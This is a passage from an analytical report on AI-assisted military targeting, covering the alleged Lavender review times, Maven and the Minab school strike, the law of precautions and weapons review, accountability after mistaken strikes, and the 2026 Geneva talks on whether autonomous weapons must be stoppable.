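The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different terms, since a database that ranks people can become a target list if officers use it as one. But the 20-second and 10% figures are allegations that no official inquiry appears to have confirmed. Several officers gave similar accounts, which is a reason to take them seriously, but those accounts could not show how the whole army worked.

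If the army gave reviewers only 20 seconds per name, as alleged, it did not have to work that fast. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a month for twenty reviewers working ten hours a day. A suspect may move house while staff check his record, but they have more than the few seconds available to respond to an incoming missile. An army that set a 20-second limit would have been deciding how many wrong names it would accept.

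### Maven, Claude and the strikes on Iran

The American air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Palantir built Maven, a targeting decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven. The company's head of UK and European operations called it "instrumental" to the US war effort, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with the officials' account.

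Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also takes in data from large language models such as Claude. According to press reports, the Pentagon used Claude within Maven against Iran, although President Trump had ordered federal agencies the day before the war began to stop using Anthropic's products. The reports do not establish that Claude chose any particular target.

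WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) refers to hundreds of US and Israeli strikes at the start of the war. Analysts cited by ARI believe that automated targeting let the Pentagon attack faster than staff could have alone. The number of strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one, because staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts can properly assess the software's recommendations.

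### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Other counts reach 175. Trump initially blamed Iran, but on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike there.

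An official told The Intercept (2026) that the military had mistaken the school for part of an adjacent Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. US Central Command used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school also appeared in public information. Reviewers who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it. Nobody would have redirected the missile in flight while believing the target was a naval building.

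No published inquiry has tied the strike to AI, though the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry may have. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that investigators found over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Semafor's sources had earlier blamed people instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if staff gave the software an old record and then trusted its output without checking the site. They would conflict if Semafor's sources meant that software played no part in the failure, and only the full report could settle whether it did.

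Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts calling for staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, people relied on the platform for the target but ignored its alerts to check the intelligence. A warning may do little good if staff can dismiss it and carry on. A requirement to attach a recent image before passing on an old target would have been harder to ignore, though staff in a hurry might have attached one without looking at it.

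Senators including Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 11 March with questions about the bombing of the school and other civilian casualties in Iran. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation of the strike within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in October. Officials told The Straits Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and sources said that senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections. A Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would not apply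 until the Pentagon declared the report complete.

### What the UN panel said about Libya

The claim that a drone attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without human authorisation goes back to a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar were attacked while retreating, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, among the weapons involved. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

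The panel's account does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The passage groups remotely piloted aircraft with autonomous weapons, so the attacks could have come from either. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but not which mode anyone had selected at the time. It does not identify a specific strike by the drone or a specific victim. The manufacturer's chief executive, who had a commercial interest in defending the drone, later said that it could not attack unless an operator gave the command.

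Even if the Kargu-2 attacked without a link, a person may already have marked its target, as happens with Ukrainian drones that use terminal guidance. To show that the Kargu-2 had searched and attacked by itself, investigators would need a recording from the drone, its settings at launch or testimony from the people who used it, and the panel published none of these.

### Attacks that people stopped

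The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's false alarm comes from a nuclear warning centre, not a targeting system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He could not launch anything himself, so he stopped a false report instead of an attack. But he acted on a reason to doubt the machine that did not depend on its sensors.

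Cases from conventional war are harder to find. Rogers rightly held fire when the airliner came within 20 nautical miles, but he reversed that decision about two minutes later. In Iraq, Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described screens that showed nonexistent missiles and marked friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. If he was right, some of these false tracks did not lead to a launch, since the Defense Science Board counted only two mistaken shootdowns. Operators may have recognised some as false, but the software may also have dropped them, or they may have been outside the area the battery was defending.

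Attacks that a person stopped rarely enter the public record because they leave no damage or deaths to prompt an inquiry. Often nobody can tell whether the person was right, because a truck that an operator refused to fire on may have driven away with either rockets or refugees. The recordings are usually secret, and publishing near misses would show the enemy how to fool the army's software. An officer who refused to fire on a genuine target may also prefer that nobody investigate.

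Nobody can work out how well supervision works from inquiries alone. Suppose software makes 1,000 mistaken proposals in a war and reviewers stop 990 of them. The other ten lead to ten inquiries, each describing a reviewer who failed. Someone who read all ten might conclude that human review was useless, even though it had stopped 99% of the mistakes. The records of operators' actions that Senate bill S.4697 would require could help correct this if they covered refusals and somebody later checked what the rejected targets had been.

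### Time, information and authority to refuse

| Case | Time | Information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | About four minutes' warning, but less than one to decide | Correct altitude on the consoles; a false report reached the captain | The captain held the firing key |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | A missile icon and no friendly reply | The crew could hold fire, but had learned to trust the software |
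| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Very short | A false ballistic missile track | Unclear in practice; making the launchers ready was enough to fire |
| Lavender, as alleged | About 20 seconds, by choice | The software's judgement and a check of the target's sex | Officers approved each target, reportedly as a formality |
| School in Minab | Probably enough for a proper check | An old record; newer images existed | Staff could have re-verified the target, but officials reportedly ignored the warnings |
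| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the air-defence cases, the crews believed they would die if they waited and the target was hostile. Waiting another minute might have saved the airliner, but a rule requiring that wait could have led to the loss of the Vincennes if the plane had been a fighter. Better information would have helped without adding that risk. The Vincennes crew needed an altitude display and a call from the Sides, and the Patriot crews needed other radars' tracks.

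People had formal authority to refuse in every case except Libya, where this is unknown, and possibly the F/A-18, but using that authority was harder. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight could not persuade colleagues who had already agreed it was an F-14. Carlson deferred to a ship with a better radar, much as participants in Holbrook's experiments deferred to a robot. Commanders can make refusal easier by asking for evidence that a target is wrong before they approve it, but only if the people under them expect to be heard.

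Neither the officers' account of Gaza nor the reports on Minab describe an enemy who reduced the time reviewers had. The building in Minab could not move, and someone who compared old and new satellite photographs could have seen the walls that separated the school from the base.

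## What the law requires before and after a strike

Comparing the photographs of Minab was probably a legal duty as well as a sensible precaution. International humanitarian law requires attackers to check their targets before a strike and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. After a strike, it provides much less for people hit by mistake.

### Article 57

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the text in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), people who plan or decide on an attack must:

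- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Under the article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Attackers must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit. If they doubt whether a school or house has a military use, they must presume that it does not.

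These duties still apply when the enemy uses deception. The protocol treats decoys and misinformation as lawful ruses, so an attacker has to expect them. The attacker must take precautions even if the enemy breaks the law by using civilians as shields.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined either. These states are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's study of custom contains rules that match Article 57. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, defends the legality of autonomous weapons but agrees that these precautions bind every state. According to the ICRC's online casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also cover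 conflicts with armed groups.

The only difference in wording is that the ICRC describes the customary duty as doing "everything feasible to cancel or suspend" an attack, while the treaty's rule on cancelling an attack does not contain the word "feasible". Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The difference probably matters little, because a court is unlikely to punish a commander for failing to do the impossible. States still disagree about which precautions are feasible, and the ICRC's casebook lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the factors for judging feasibility.

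### Does the law require a weapon that can be recalled?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models choose military targets, interprets the rule on cancelling attacks as a requirement that humans "be able to intervene". If that requirement applied to every weapon throughout its flight, it would outlaw artillery, a ban no army accepts.

Jensen takes nearly the opposite view and finds no clear requirement of human judgement in Article 57. He wants the law to demand the "best application possible" of its rules, whether a person or a machine applies them. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". Under this approach, software that detected a school bus and broke off the attack could satisfy the duty to cancel, although a good decoy would defeat the software.

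Winter's article for JURIST cites a survey of proposals that range from a power to cancel or suspend attacks to direct human control "at all times". Winter prefers the stricter proposals because AI can be biased, but that is a better argument for a new rule than for a particular reading of Article 57.

The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the chosen weapon made it impossible. If the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require that weapon. Instructions given before launch are not enough on their own. This is the most convincing reading because Article 57 expressly covers the choice of weapon and requires only feasible precautions.

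Three weapons show how the duty changes:

| Weapon | Time for the scene to change | Control after launch | What the attacker must mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About 40 seconds | None | Check before firing, and hold the next round if something is wrong |
| Missile with an abort function | A few minutes | An operator can cancel while the link works | Watch the target and cancel if necessary |
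| Drone that searches for an hour without a link | Up to 60 minutes | None | Foresee everything it might strike, or choose another weapon |

Neither the shell nor the drone can be recalled, but civilians are far more likely to arrive before the drone strikes. At the rate assumed earlier for the map cells, one arrival every ten hours on average, the chance that civilians will arrive is about 0.1% during the shell's flight and almost 10% during the drone's search.

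The ICRC's reading removes an incentive to buy missiles without an abort function. An army could reduce its duties that way if the law required people to cancel attacks only when their weapon allowed it. The reading also means that a commander who expects the enemy to jam the link cannot rely on an abort function as a precaution. A commander who has fibre-optic drones within range would need a good reason to send a drone that nobody could stop. If no controllable weapon would work, the commander could lawfully use the autonomous one only after establishing that every strike it might make would be lawful.

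### A soldier who surrenders after launch

Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Soldiers are *hors de combat* if they clearly express an intention to surrender or if their wounds leave them defenceless, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Someone who runs from a drone has therefore not surrendered, though running may be a frightened person's natural response.

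If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands to the camera of a drone launched at him, an operator who sees this and can turn the drone away must do so. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones in this way, and operators have guided them to Ukrainian lines. If the soldier raises his hands two seconds before impact, when it is too late to turn the drone away, the operator has probably not broken the law. The same is true of a gunner whose shell is already in the air when a soldier surrenders.

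A drone that searches for people without a link to an operator is harder to justify. Its users know before launch that someone may try to surrender and that no person will see them do so. Having chosen this weapon weakens any argument by its users that they had no opportunity to recognise the surrender. The ICRC, which wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons, argues that using them in large numbers could already violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

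Better software might recognise raised hands, but an enemy soldier could raise his hands to make the drone turn away and then open fire. Feigning surrender to kill is perfidy, which is illegal, but designers would still be tempted to make the software ignore ambiguous gestures, including genuine attempts to surrender.

### Article 36 and software updates

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not bound by the article but carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, which in a modern war should include use under jamming.

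A state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. According to the ICRC, this includes changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Retraining the classifier would require another review, as would adding a new type of target or restoring the weapon's permission to fire after 5 seconds of clear signal instead of 30. Correcting a typo on the operator's screen would not. A navigation update is a less obvious case, but it could require a review if the weapon relies on its estimated position to stay out of a village.

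Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, explains that weapons reviews traditionally dealt with hardware and with software that stayed the same once the weapon was in service. Manufacturers can now send updates by radio, and the US Air Force has adopted a common architecture that lets it run different companies' software on the same uncrewed aircraft. If four types of aircraft can each run software from three companies, there are twelve combinations to assess, and an update to one company's software affects four of them.

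An enemy that keeps changing its jamming makes updates more urgent. If engineers release a new version every week and a review takes a month, each version will be out of date before its review ends. Reviewers could approve a range of minor changes in advance and require a new review for anything that affects target selection or the ability to stop an attack. This would not work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that lawful use requires.

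States carry out these reviews themselves, and the protocol does not require them to publish the results. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that no state has publicly disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a state carried out a review or whether the review considered enemy interference.

### Can a targeted person object before a strike?

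The law of war does not give a targeted person a hearing. Armies may attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, and notice of an individual strike would let them escape. A warning under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives civilians a chance to leave, but it does not give them a right to argue that the army has chosen the wrong building.

Court challenges to targeting decisions have failed in the United States. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen, sued to stop the government from killing his son. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the father lacked standing and that the case raised political questions outside the court's power. An American drone killed al-Aulaqi the following year. The journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, who believed he was on a kill list, persuaded a judge to let his claim proceed in 2018, but the government invoked state secrets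 and he eventually lost.

As a limited alternative, hospitals and aid organisations can give armed forces their coordinates and ask to be put on a no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, did this for its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked the hospital anyway and killed 42 people. Its crew thought they were firing at a different building, which the Taliban had seized.

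MSF telephoned US forces about 12 minutes after the firing began. By the US military's account, headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, by which time the aircraft had stopped firing. An onboard fault had also prevented the aircraft from sending video or receiving electronic messages. The objection arrived too late even though there were people on the aircraft and the caller knew whom to telephone, which a family under a drone searching for targets usually would not.

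Notification can also be dangerous. Some medical organisations in Syria stopped sharing coordinates because they feared that Russian and Syrian forces would use them to choose targets.

### Investigations and complaints

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which cover failures to act and the duties of commanders. Commanders must prevent, stop and report violations by people under their command. In practice, the armed force that carried out a strike usually runs the first inquiry, and its investigators may depend on the officers whose decisions they are examining.

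After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. MSF wanted an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, set up under Article 90 of Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it. States can accept the commission's authority in advance and later withdraw that acceptance, as Russia did in 2019. The Russian bill, quoted in WordDisk's *Geneva Protocol I*, cited the risk that states acting in bad faith would abuse the commission's powers.

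Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that an independent investigation must follow the targeted killing of a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. The ruling gives courts a standard for judging an inquiry, but the family of the person killed still needs evidence that the inquiry was inadequate.

Civilians who complain about a strike often know only the time and place of the explosion. The army may reply that it has no record of an attack there. With autonomous weapons, that reply could be honest, because a unit that sent ten drones to search an area may not know which of them struck a particular house.

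### Compensation and state responsibility

Victims can rarely sue for combat damage. American law bars claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in wartime, and Israeli law has a similar exemption. The United States can make voluntary condolence payments without admitting fault, and after Kunduz it paid about $6,000 for each person killed. These payments do not entitle the family to an explanation.

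One state can bring a claim against another. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. In 1996, almost eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, again without admitting liability. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and victims cannot bring one.

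Autonomy should not let a state deny that a strike was its own act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* relies on the rule that a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. It applies the rule to cyber weapons, but the reasoning also covers drones. If an army launches a drone, the strike is attributable to the state whether a person or the software chose the target.

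The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule. Article 57 mostly concerns how carefully people act, so a strike that kills a family may be lawful if staff took every feasible precaution. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold states responsible for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if no individual committed a crime. The proposal would help victims who cannot prove anyone's intent, but a state would have to accept it first.

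### Criminal liability

War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and software has neither in the legal sense. *Warfare* (2026) argues that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame. That is right if they knew the weapon was likely to hit civilians. But an operator who honestly relied on a certified system would normally have a good defence, and an engineer who missed a flaw two years earlier would be even harder to convict.

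Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is also criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* considers whether knowing what an autonomous system can do counts as such knowledge. It points out that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before it causes harm. The rule is also difficult to apply because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

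The case against a commander is stronger when the commander has already seen the weapon fail. Suppose a drone attacks a farm vehicle on Monday, and staff tell the commander that the software cannot distinguish such vehicles from rocket launchers. If the commander sends the same drone over the same farms on Tuesday, prosecutors can use the warning as evidence, whereas for Monday's attack they might have had only the result.

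Prosecution also depends on who has jurisdiction. The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court. The court can still try their citizens for crimes committed on a member state's territory, but it has no police force to arrest them.

### The records an inquiry needs

Investigators need to reconstruct what people decided, what the weapon detected and whether anyone could have stopped the strike. The enemy may have removed part of the evidence, and a one-way drone destroys its memory when it explodes.

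| Record | What it can establish | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and permissions | Target type, area, time limit and who approved them | Staff give orders by voice, or the enemy destroys the command post |
| Software version and settings | Which classifier and lost-link default the weapon used | An update overwrites the old version |
| Sensor data | What the weapon detected and how it classified it | Jamming blocks transmission and the explosion destroys the onboard copy |
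| Link status | Whether a stop order could have arrived | The weapon's half of the record is lost with it |
| Position and time | Where the weapon was when it attacked | Spoofing puts false positions in an otherwise intact record |
| Operator's display and actions | What the reviewer saw and did | Nobody records the display, or the enemy hits the control station |

If a drone loses its link 400 metres from the target while flying at 30 metres a second, the operator never receives the last 13 seconds of video. Those seconds might show a child running up to a truck, or the software switching to another vehicle. If the operator's log records only that the signal was lost, it does not show whether a jammer, a hill or a broken antenna was the cause. A drone that destroys itself when jammed also destroys the evidence it carries.

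False records can mislead investigators more than missing ones. If an enemy spoofed a drone's navigation, the drone's log may place it over open ground when it was over a village. The wreckage would show where it came down, if investigators can reach the site. In enemy territory they usually cannot, and an enemy who collects the wreckage can decide what to reveal.

Armies can protect pre-launch records by storing copies of the orders, map, software and settings away from the weapon. During the flight, the drone can send short reports whenever it has a link, and a second drone can film the attack from outside the jammed area. A recorder built to survive the explosion would add weight and might give the enemy useful information about the software. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that auditable decision logs are difficult to produce and that frequent updates make them harder to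 keep current. Records from simulations and test flights can help investigators reproduce an error, but they cannot replace a record of the attack.

### Correcting the next strike

An inquiry into a mistaken strike can help prevent others, since one faulty record or classifier may lead to many. If investigators find that a building on the target list is a school, staff can remove it and check other entries from the same source. If they find that the software confuses two kinds of vehicle, the army can withdraw that version, restrict where units use it or require a person to approve strikes on either kind.

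The correction has to reach every unit and ally that uses the same data or software. This is difficult if the findings are secret, or if the manufacturer will not let government engineers examine its algorithm. Retraining may remove one error and introduce another, so the corrected version needs its own tests and probably another legal review. An inquiry that only blames an operator may leave the software unchanged.

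Delay can do just as much harm. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a day, and a flaw causes a wrongful strike on one flight in 200. During a six-month inquiry, the flaw would cause about 90 wrongful strikes. Finding it within a week would reduce the total to three or four. But the army may not know that it needs an inquiry, because a drone that mistakes a farm vehicle for a rocket launcher will report that it destroyed a rocket launcher.

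Officials may also have reasons not to finish a report. Once it is complete, commanders have notice of the flaw, so a similar strike later is harder to defend as an honest mistake. A report can also embarrass the government, and the Pentagon's report on Minab was reportedly held back for political reasons.

The army does not have to wait for the final report before suspending the software for similar targets. It could do so as soon as there is credible evidence of a mistake, and restore the software if investigators find nothing wrong. An enemy could exploit this by faking evidence of civilian deaths to ground a whole fleet. Limiting the suspension to one software version and one kind of target would give the enemy less reason to try, and units could still attack those targets if a person checked each one.

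## Should the ability to stop a weapon be a binding rule?

Armies can withdraw faulty software after an inquiry, but no treaty expressly requires them to buy weapons that a person can stop in flight. Existing law requires attackers to cancel an unlawful attack if they feasibly can, but governments disagree about whether the weapon must make this possible. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the Geneva body that discusses lethal autonomous weapons, worked on this and related questions from 2024 to 2026, but the final report it adopted on 4 September 2026 does not bind any state.

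### What "and/or" allows

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft that he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a measure on stopping lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). States should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carry a mechanism that destroys or disables them automatically. A manufacturer can therefore comply in three ways, and they differ most when an enemy cuts the link:

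| What the weapon has | While the link works | After the enemy cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| A stop order only | A person can stop it | Nobody can stop it, and this measure sets no time limit |
| A self-destruct timer only | It needs no link, and nobody can stop it | It stays active until the timer runs out |
| Both | A person can stop it | It stays active until the timer runs out |

A timer is a poor substitute for a stop order. Suppose a drone searches for 30 minutes and then destroys itself. If civilians arrive at a random moment during the search, the drone stays dangerous for another 15 minutes on average. The operator in the earlier school-bus example needed only 17 seconds to turn the drone away.

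"Self-deactivation" may require even less than a timer. In the 1996 protocol on mines, which is part of the same UN convention under which the Geneva talks are held, the term means that a weapon stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. If the December draft uses it in the same sense, almost any battery-powered drone would comply.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close these gaps, but it would rule out weapons such as the Harpy when they fly without a link. States that own such weapons would probably have refused the change. The draft also leaves "timely" undefined, and it introduces all its measures on human control with "should", although it words several other provisions as prohibitions.

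### From the June draft to the final report

The June 2026 draft went further in some respects. Ireland later said that it recognised the need for predictable, reliable and traceable weapons, and for legal reviews after modifications. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a draft of the final report followed on 7 July. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, says states should keep several parts of the text then under discussion, including "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon.

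Much of the text was cut in the following days. On 3 September, in den Bosch explained one deletion, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. A paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons had used "shall", which some states rejected as treaty language. He thought "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph. Drafters of a rule on stop functions face the same choice of verb if they don't know whether the rule will be binding.

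Negotiators apparently also dropped limits on changes to a weapon's mission on the evening of 4 September or overnight. That afternoon, Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on such changes, according to a United Nations transcript. The following week, Norway and France listed the limits among the things missing from the final report. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots as saying that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours.

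The following comparison draws on the December text, later descriptions of the drafts, and statements about the final report. Most of those statements come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, this one of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption.

| Subject | December 2025 | Summer 2026 drafts | Final report |
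|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation and/or an automatic mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | Not among the losses that states listed |
| Changes to the mission | The system may not make significant changes without human intervention | Only a person may change targets or mission | Removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Specific ban removed |
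| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned in those words | Included | Removed |
| Legal review after modifications | Included | Included in June | Removed |

Norway, France, Ireland, Brazil and the ICRC all described what the final report lacked, and none mentioned deactivation, so the report may have kept some version of the deactivation measure. Any such version could be very general, because the ICRC told the meeting that the report recalled principles of law without giving the specific guidance that developers and users need. Norway said the report did list some basic measures for keeping human control.

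Two of the cuts matter for stop functions even if the measure itself survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators removed references to design and development. This matters because engineers have to build in a receiver or a timer, and a commander cannot add one on the day of an attack. The loss of reviews after modification matters because a software update could change what a weapon does when it loses contact.

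The wording on the human role seems to have changed too. The December draft called for "human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both nouns. Delegations describing the final report used the phrase "control and human judgment". Italy said that people could exercise these "directly or indirectly". A state could argue that a timer is a form of indirect control, even though nobody can use it to correct a mistake.

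### Which weapons the report covers

A rule on stopping autonomous weapons applies only to weapons that meet the definition of one. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June draft, which covered components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. In den Bosch stated for the record, before the final report was adopted, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own target after losing contact would therefore count even if its maker sold it as a remotely piloted weapon.

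However, the definition excludes weapons that attack a specific target or group of targets chosen by people. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attack's planners had identified. A class of targets, such as every tank of one model, does not count as such a group if the system decides which ones to attack. Most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance would probably fall outside the definition because an operator marks the target, so the measure on deactivation would not apply to them.

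Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. It argued, in another United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. An operator's approval also becomes less reliable after a link fails, as in the earlier example of a truck on a busy road. Ireland and New Zealand supported Brazil's suggestion to add the time and circumstances of the attack to the definition. A definition that accounted for time could cover a drone acting on an hour-old approval but not one seconds from impact.

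### What governments want

Russia accepts that human control helps armies comply with the law, but says each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". It told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its position is partly reasonable, because a torpedo and a ship's gun need different controls. But if each state chooses its own form of control, a state could choose a timer and claim to have complied.

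Turkey said the report should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the report as a basis for a binding instrument. Turkey is right to reject constant direct control as a general standard, because it would be impossible for many weapons near a jammer. But a treaty could require less, such as that a weapon stop choosing targets when it loses contact.

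The United States praised the group's progress on the human element and asked for several more years of work, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It did not ask for binding rules, and Reuters reports that it prefers national guidelines. This fits its own policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the policy requires human judgement over the use of force but not manual control of the weapon. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the legal nature of any result. In November, Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

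China's position is less clear. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva group listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: lethality, no human control at any point in the task, "impossibility of termination" (nobody can stop the weapon once it has started), indiscriminate effects, and an ability to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, as the list seems to imply, China would accept an unstoppable weapon that reliably attacked only tanks. In September China supported further rules within the convention but asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

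Austria wants humans to remain in control at all times, and it wants a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It said another round of discussion would not settle the questions the group had left open. Brazil also wants a binding protocol, and regretted that the final report no longer included the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

The United Kingdom welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that preserved the consensus. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a story in The Guardian, lists Britain among several arms-producing countries that favoured a non-binding agreement in November. It also lists Ukraine, China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine may have less to lose from a protocol than its use of drones suggests, if the protocol kept the exclusion for targets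 that an operator has marked.

### 163 votes in New York and a two-year mandate in Geneva

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. These resolutions do not bind states, and a state that votes for one does not necessarily support a treaty. The Assembly's 2025 resolution reaffirmed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, a principle that even opponents of new rules accept.

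The resolution in New York passed despite five votes against it. In Geneva, the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. When they met for the Seventh Review Conference on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

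Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports that Russia wanted to limit statements by the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week, and that some formal meetings were later cancelled because of procedural disputes. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

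On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. The Swiss foreign ministry says they will decide its legal form after finishing the text, according to Al Bayan. Negotiators could therefore spend two years on a measure about deactivation and then make it voluntary. Leaving the legal form open might also help them, because a state that opposes a treaty can discuss what a stop function should do without first agreeing to be bound.

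### Could anyone check that a stop function works?

A stop function is partly testable. An inspector can stand on a range, send the order and see whether the weapon turns away. If each weapon has the same chance *p* of failing to stop, the chance that *n* weapons chosen at random all stop is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

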